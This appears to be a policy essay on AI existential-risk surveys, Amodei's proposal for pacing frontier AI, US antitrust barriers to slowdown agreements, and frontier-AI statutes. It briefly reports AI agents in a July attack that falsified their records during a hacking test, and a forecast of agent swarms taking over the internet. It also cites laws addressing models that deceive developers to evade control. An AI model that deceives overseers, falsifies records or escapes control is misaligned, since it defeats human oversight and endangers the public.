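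Survey answers can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median in the 40–60% range on nearly the same question that had produced 5% among researchers. Inside the companies, more than a handful of people are concerned. More than 1,300 employees signed a letter in July 2026 asking for ways to slow automated AI development, though someone could sign it without believing in a 10% chance of extinction.

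People at AI companies also read the same essays and argue with the same colleagues, and someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy is less likely to join a company that wants to build it. Ten worried employees are therefore weaker evidence than ten people who became worried independently. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when a Swedish newspaper polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts, the most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at one university. The three may share an argument, but their agreement doesn't show whether it is a good one.

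When researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, the median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers vary far less than those of human experts, probably because the models were trained on the same published polls. Their similar answers add almost no evidence beyond those polls.

Testimony like Coxon's is therefore a good reason to let outsiders inspect the companies and check what he describes, but it is weak evidence about whether the risk is 2% or 20%.

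### Why a high probability is not yet a difference in kind

Surveys that ask for the probability of extinction from AI don't show whether respondents think AI needs a new kind of rule. Suppose two researchers both answer 10%. One thinks the danger comes from careless testing, and that licences like those for nuclear plants would remove most of it. The other expects a superintelligence to pass every test and then escape. Only the second believes that AI needs a new kind of rule. Low answers are just as ambiguous, since someone may say 1% because they expect governments to ban superintelligence in time.

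A better survey would ask each person to estimate the risk under three sets of rules: today's, the strictest that governments already apply to other dangerous products, and those strictest rules plus a ban on building superintelligence. The answers below are invented.

| | Today's rules | Strictest existing kinds of rules | The same, plus a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 10% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
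| Researcher B | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| Researcher C | 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Researcher A is much more worried than Researcher C about AI as things stand, but would be content with familiar regulation. Researcher B's and C's estimates of the danger differ by a factor of ten, but both think familiar regulation would hardly reduce it. So only B and C believe that building superhuman AI is a different kind of risk from ordinary business competition.

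Existing polls mostly don't measure whether people think building superhuman AI is a different kind of risk from ordinary business competition. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that 83% of Americans in a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, favoured regulating AI or slowing it down, but "regulating" could mean enforcing existing laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) comes somewhat closer. Most of the national security experts in its survey, which the Future of Life Institute supported, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. This suggests they think the present course may be too dangerous, but it doesn't show which rules they think would make it safe.

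*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to addressing the three-part question. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks for the study. They gave 18 of them a greater than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if business continued as usual. With pragmatic safety measures in place, only five stayed above 10%. Those five included dangerous AI capabilities but not competitive dynamics, which the experts had ranked among the most severe risks. This seems to be only weak support for a difference in kind, because environmental harm and unemployment, which are old problems, also stayed above 10%. The study also counted some recoverable harms as catastrophes, such as a financial loss of more than $100 billion in which nobody died.

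## How competition law and regulators have treated the claim

In September 2026, US competition officials had to respond to a proposal from the head of Anthropic, who wanted frontier developers to slow down together and asked the government to relax competition law so that they could discuss it. AI needs no special treatment under competition law if existing law already lets companies do everything that safety requires, but a law written to make rivals compete gets in the way if safety requires them to hold each other back.

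### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposes slowing down and gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer, and the July attack on Hugging Face convinced him that more capable agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

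Amodei doesn't want to halt progress. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. His plan has three steps:

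1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI progresses unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step includes pacing agreements among frontier developers to limit how fast they make their models more capable. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, the limits could cover the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Companies could also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computers at a certain rate would have to pass particular alignment tests before its developer developed it further.

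Amodei says some of this is "legally challenging". In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety discussions between companies. It is unclear from this wording whether he also wanted the waiver to cover agreements to slow down, which put competitors in a very different legal position from talking about safety. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* interprets the waiver as covering limits on the rate of progress. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

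### How the law treats agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so it doesn't apply to a company that decides alone to slow its AI development. It also doesn't apply to a single firm's predatory pricing, which falls under the Act's rule on monopolization.

Courts judge these agreements in two main ways. Some are automatically illegal, or illegal "per se", including agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers, rig bids or produce less. Once a plaintiff has proved such an agreement, the court won't listen to arguments that the price was fair or the cause was good. The managers responsible can go to prison for up to ten years.

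Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for instance by creating a product that neither could make alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

Holland & Knight expect the choice between these two methods to decide the outcome for a pacing agreement. A good motive doesn't make an automatically illegal agreement lawful. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that higher ones had improved their clients' defence, but it still held the boycott automatically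 illegal.

The Court had dealt with safety more directly in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Court held that a company can't defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, and it did so without ruling that the society's claim was false. It called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had chosen competition, so any exceptions were up to Congress.

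The engineers said that price competition made buildings less safe, and Amodei similarly says that a commercial race makes AI less safe. The harm he fears is vastly greater and might be impossible to repair, but the Court's reasoning didn't depend on how much harm an unsafe building would cause. AI companies could point out that the engineers' ban covered every project, even the simplest, whereas a pacing agreement might cover only models that failed a safety test. Such an agreement would be narrower, but its purpose would still be to restrain competition.

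### An agreed delay and a shared warning

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each have 10 million subscribers who pay $20 a month. Both plan to release a better model on 1 January at the same price, and the improvement is worth $5 a month to each subscriber. The companies then agree to wait until 1 July. Over those six months, the 20 million subscribers lose $5 a month each, or $600 million in total. If the subscribers sue and prove that loss, the court triples it to $1.8 billion.

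Suppose too that the companies use the delay to work on a fault, and reduce its chance of causing $200 billion in damage from 2% to 1%. The delay then prevents $2 billion of expected damage, more than three times what it costs the subscribers. A legislator might well approve of the delay. But a court that saw only an agreement to restrict output would ignore the $2 billion. Under the rule of reason, the companies would have to present the $2 billion as a benefit to competition, and *Professional Engineers* makes that difficult.

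In a second case, Alder discovers that AI agents can get past a widely used security filter. It tells Birch how the attack works and how to block it, and neither company mentions release dates. Birch needs three weeks to install the fix and decides on its own to delay its model's release. Customers still wait, but the companies never agreed to a delay, and the fix makes Birch's model safer.

US authorities addressed a similar kind of sharing in a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. They said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The statement covered technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not prices, output or business plans.

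Alder could also legally delay its model alone. But if 2 million of its subscribers switched to Birch on 1 January, it would lose $240 million in revenue by July. That loss is the main reason for wanting an agreement. A third possibility is a new law that makes both companies wait. They would then be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other, so they would not need an antitrust waiver.

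Joint testing is harder to classify. Alder and Birch might set up a shared laboratory and agree not to release any model until the laboratory has tested it. Under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, courts can accept a restriction that is secondary to a useful joint project and reasonably necessary for it. If the tests take four weeks, a four-week wait is easier to justify than a six-month one.

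John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies made trouble for themselves by publicly calling for a slowdown. According to the French technology site Clubic, he says they could have emphasized joint work on safety protocols and presented later releases as only a consequence of that work. This is good legal advice, but it helps only if the joint work takes as long as the delay needed for safety.

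### Whether companies need an exemption

Most of the current and former competition officials who have commented see no need for an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", Mondaq reports. His predecessor Lina Khan argued that existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said AI companies don't have to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law allows legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, thought the existing framework was sufficient. He invited AI companies to bring their concerns to him, and the department was considering new guidance.

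Ferguson described his view as personal and said President Trump would set the government's AI policy, according to The Indian Express. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk. Sam Altman supported common federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

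These statements answer only part of Amodei's request. Even if Kanter and Altman are right that companies may cooperate on safety, an agreement to delay new models would still be legally dangerous. Mondaq distinguishes in roughly the same way between sharing warnings about a model's weaknesses, which resembles the cybersecurity exchanges that officials approved in 2014, and discussing release dates or the pace of development, which comes close to an agreement on output. So when officials say that no exemption is necessary, they may mean that companies can do enough for safety without agreeing to slow down. Whether that is true depends partly on facts about AI, about which competition officials have no special knowledge.

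David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, thinks competition law could accept more than this. He argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and favour competition, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. An attack that disabled the internet would stop most companies from selling anything, and extinction would end every market. The argument is ingenious because it expresses safety in terms of output, which an antitrust court can measure. However, the engineers could have made the same argument about bridges, since a collapse also reduces supply. A court would probably want evidence that a particular delay would prevent a particular catastrophe, and nobody can yet provide that for superintelligence.

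Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and another former official of the division, warned that companies can be accused of fixing quality when they agree not to improve their products. Clubic reports that he was discussing an agreement not to deploy safety measures, but the same theory could cover an agreement not to make models more capable. The site compares this with a European case in which carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhaust technology paid fines of about $1 billion for agreeing not to go beyond what the law required. Unlike the carmakers, AI companies would be slowing down to give safety more attention, but they would also be withholding improvements customers want, perhaps including better medical research.

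A panel of antitrust experts convened by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, discussed the matter in November. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted official guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One expert doubted that *Professional Engineers* lets officials weigh safety against competition, and said officials lack the expertise to do so. Another opposed an exemption because they thought the government should regulate frontier AI before it causes harm, arguing that developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. So a person can think AI is exceptionally dangerous and still want competition law to stay as it is.

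Guidance would help companies only up to a point. The Justice Department, for instance, uses business review letters to tell companies whether it intends to challenge their plans. Such a letter might influence a court, but it wouldn't stop customers from suing.

Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. Their case relies heavily on the events of 12 September, when leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly welcomed Amodei's proposals. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google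 And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). To win, they will have to prove that the companies made an actual agreement, and praising the same essay on the same day doesn't necessarily show that they did.

Even a lawful plan can be expensive to defend. Clubic notes that a government investigation of this kind can take years and require companies to produce millions of pages of documents. Companies also have less general advice than before, because the authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They began asking for ideas on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by that summer, when *The "Safety" Cartel*, on the commentary site aicentral, described the gap. The government doesn't appear to have granted AI companies a waiver or issued guidance on pacing by early December.

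An exemption for AI passed by Congress would have some precedent. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government used the Defense Production Act to let competing companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment, and gave them a defence against antitrust claims. But that arrangement allowed companies to produce and distribute more, while a pacing agreement would allow them to do less.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

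Many critics think the proposal would mainly protect the companies that made it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being a duopoly seeking a pretext for a cartel. He had argued in August that a regulator for AI would cause long waits for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China, as Fortune (2026) reported. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, wrote that the rules can't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

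*Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, explains the charge as one of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic accepts outside evaluators for itself and asks the government to impose them on everyone else. Suppose that evaluation costs each developer $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on evaluation, while one with $200 million would spend 25%. The larger company might gain from the rule even though it also had to pay.

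Established companies have misused safety rules before. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court considered how makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had kept a plastic competitor out of an influential fire safety code. The steel makers did raise safety objections, but they also recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic. The proposal to approve plastic failed by 394 votes to 390, so the recruits decided the outcome.

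The charge is plausible, but a self-interested motive doesn't show that a warning is false. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, supported international limits on them in 1986, when it could hope to profit from substitutes, but CFCs were in fact damaging the ozone layer.

People's motives affect how far others should rely on their word. Il Foglio complains that Amodei doesn't explain how he reached his forecast that agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. That forecast deserves much less weight than the records of the July attack, which outside investigators examined and which OpenAI had no commercial reason to invent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting Amodei decide the pace, especially as Anthropic was winning the race at the time.

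Who gains from a rule also depends on its details. If every company has to delay its next model by six months, the leader keeps its lead. If the rule instead caps how capable models may be, the leader has to wait while the others catch up. A revenue threshold can spare small companies the cost of evaluation, but it would leave a dangerous model from a small company unevaluated.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be one of its evaluators. An evaluator that earns so much from the company it inspects has a reason to keep that company happy. A government could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from an industry-wide levy.

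### Where statutes already treat frontier AI separately

Competition officials resist a special exception, but legislators have put the most capable AI models in a separate legal category. The EU's AI Act (2024) has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to plan for "catastrophic risk". New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law.

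| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those whose capabilities match or exceed the most advanced models; the Act presumes this above 10^25 training operations | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Much the same as California |
| Harm in question | Serious effects on the EU market, health, safety, security, rights or society that can spread widely | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Much the same as California |
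| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report critical incidents | Similar, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents |

All three laws use capability to determine which models fall under the special rules, then base developers' obligations mostly on possible harm. A developer can't escape California's law by showing that its model is harmless. The EU is slightly more flexible, because a developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold can argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also apply the rules to models below the threshold.

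Computing power is only a rough measure of capability. If better methods each year halve the computation needed for a given level of capability, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today will take 5 × 10^25 in two years, too few to come under California's law but still above the European threshold. Legislators use the measure anyway because a company can estimate how much computing power a training run will take before it starts, but nobody can measure a model's capability until the model exists.

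An earlier version of the RAISE Act gave expected harm a bigger role. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The ban, which isn't in the final law, resembled the negligence rule, except that it would have applied before anybody was hurt.

These categories support parts of the claim that AI is a different kind of risk. All three laws impose duties before any harm occurs. SB 53 also lists ways a model might cause a catastrophe, including "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Price-fixing laws don't have to cover a machine that acts against the wishes of the people in charge.

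But none of the laws requires the harm to be irreparable. Many plane crashes have killed more than 50 people, and governments regulate aviation without treating it as a threat to humanity's future. Other industries also have to write safety plans and report accidents. The laws distinguish frontier AI from ordinary software much more than from other hazardous industries.

The laws also differ in how well they cover a model that a company never sells. The EU's Act generally doesn't apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a system like the internal one that did most of the damage in July. California requires large developers to tell the state about any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of a model. They must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe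 and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such deception. Lawyers could dispute whether the July agents, which practised falsifying their records during a hacking test, would meet that description.

### Limits on development itself

At the end of November, Amodei moved from private agreements to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to a summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a blog post otherwise very hostile to him, developers would have to assess a new model before training it or using it internally, and the government could block either step if the risk was unacceptable. If Congress passed such a law, companies wouldn't need a waiver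 to obey it.

Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Competition law allows this because the company acted alone. The delay is some evidence that Amodei means what he says, though outsiders can't easily tell how much of it would have happened anyway.

Most of these principles have precedents. Drug companies test their products before selling them, and bank supervisors already work inside the largest banks. The speed limit is much more unusual, because governments rarely restrict how fast a company may improve its own technology. It would also be hard to enforce. The New Indian Express points out that Cold War treaties could limit missiles because satellites could count them, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering everyday questions. Embedded evaluators would therefore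 have a larger role than bank supervisors, since they would have to detect forbidden research as well as unsafe practices.

Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. The Future of Life Institute has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but neither the United States nor the EU appears to have enacted one as of early December 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a more limited measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. The bill would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before releasing them. The programme would also study whether such systems could become superintelligent or escape human control.

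A ban would also need a definition that officials could apply before anyone had built a superintelligence. The usual definition compares a finished system with humans, so a company couldn't use it to decide which training run to cancel. Companies could apply a limit on computing power in advance, but it would prohibit some harmless models and miss dangerous ones that needed less.
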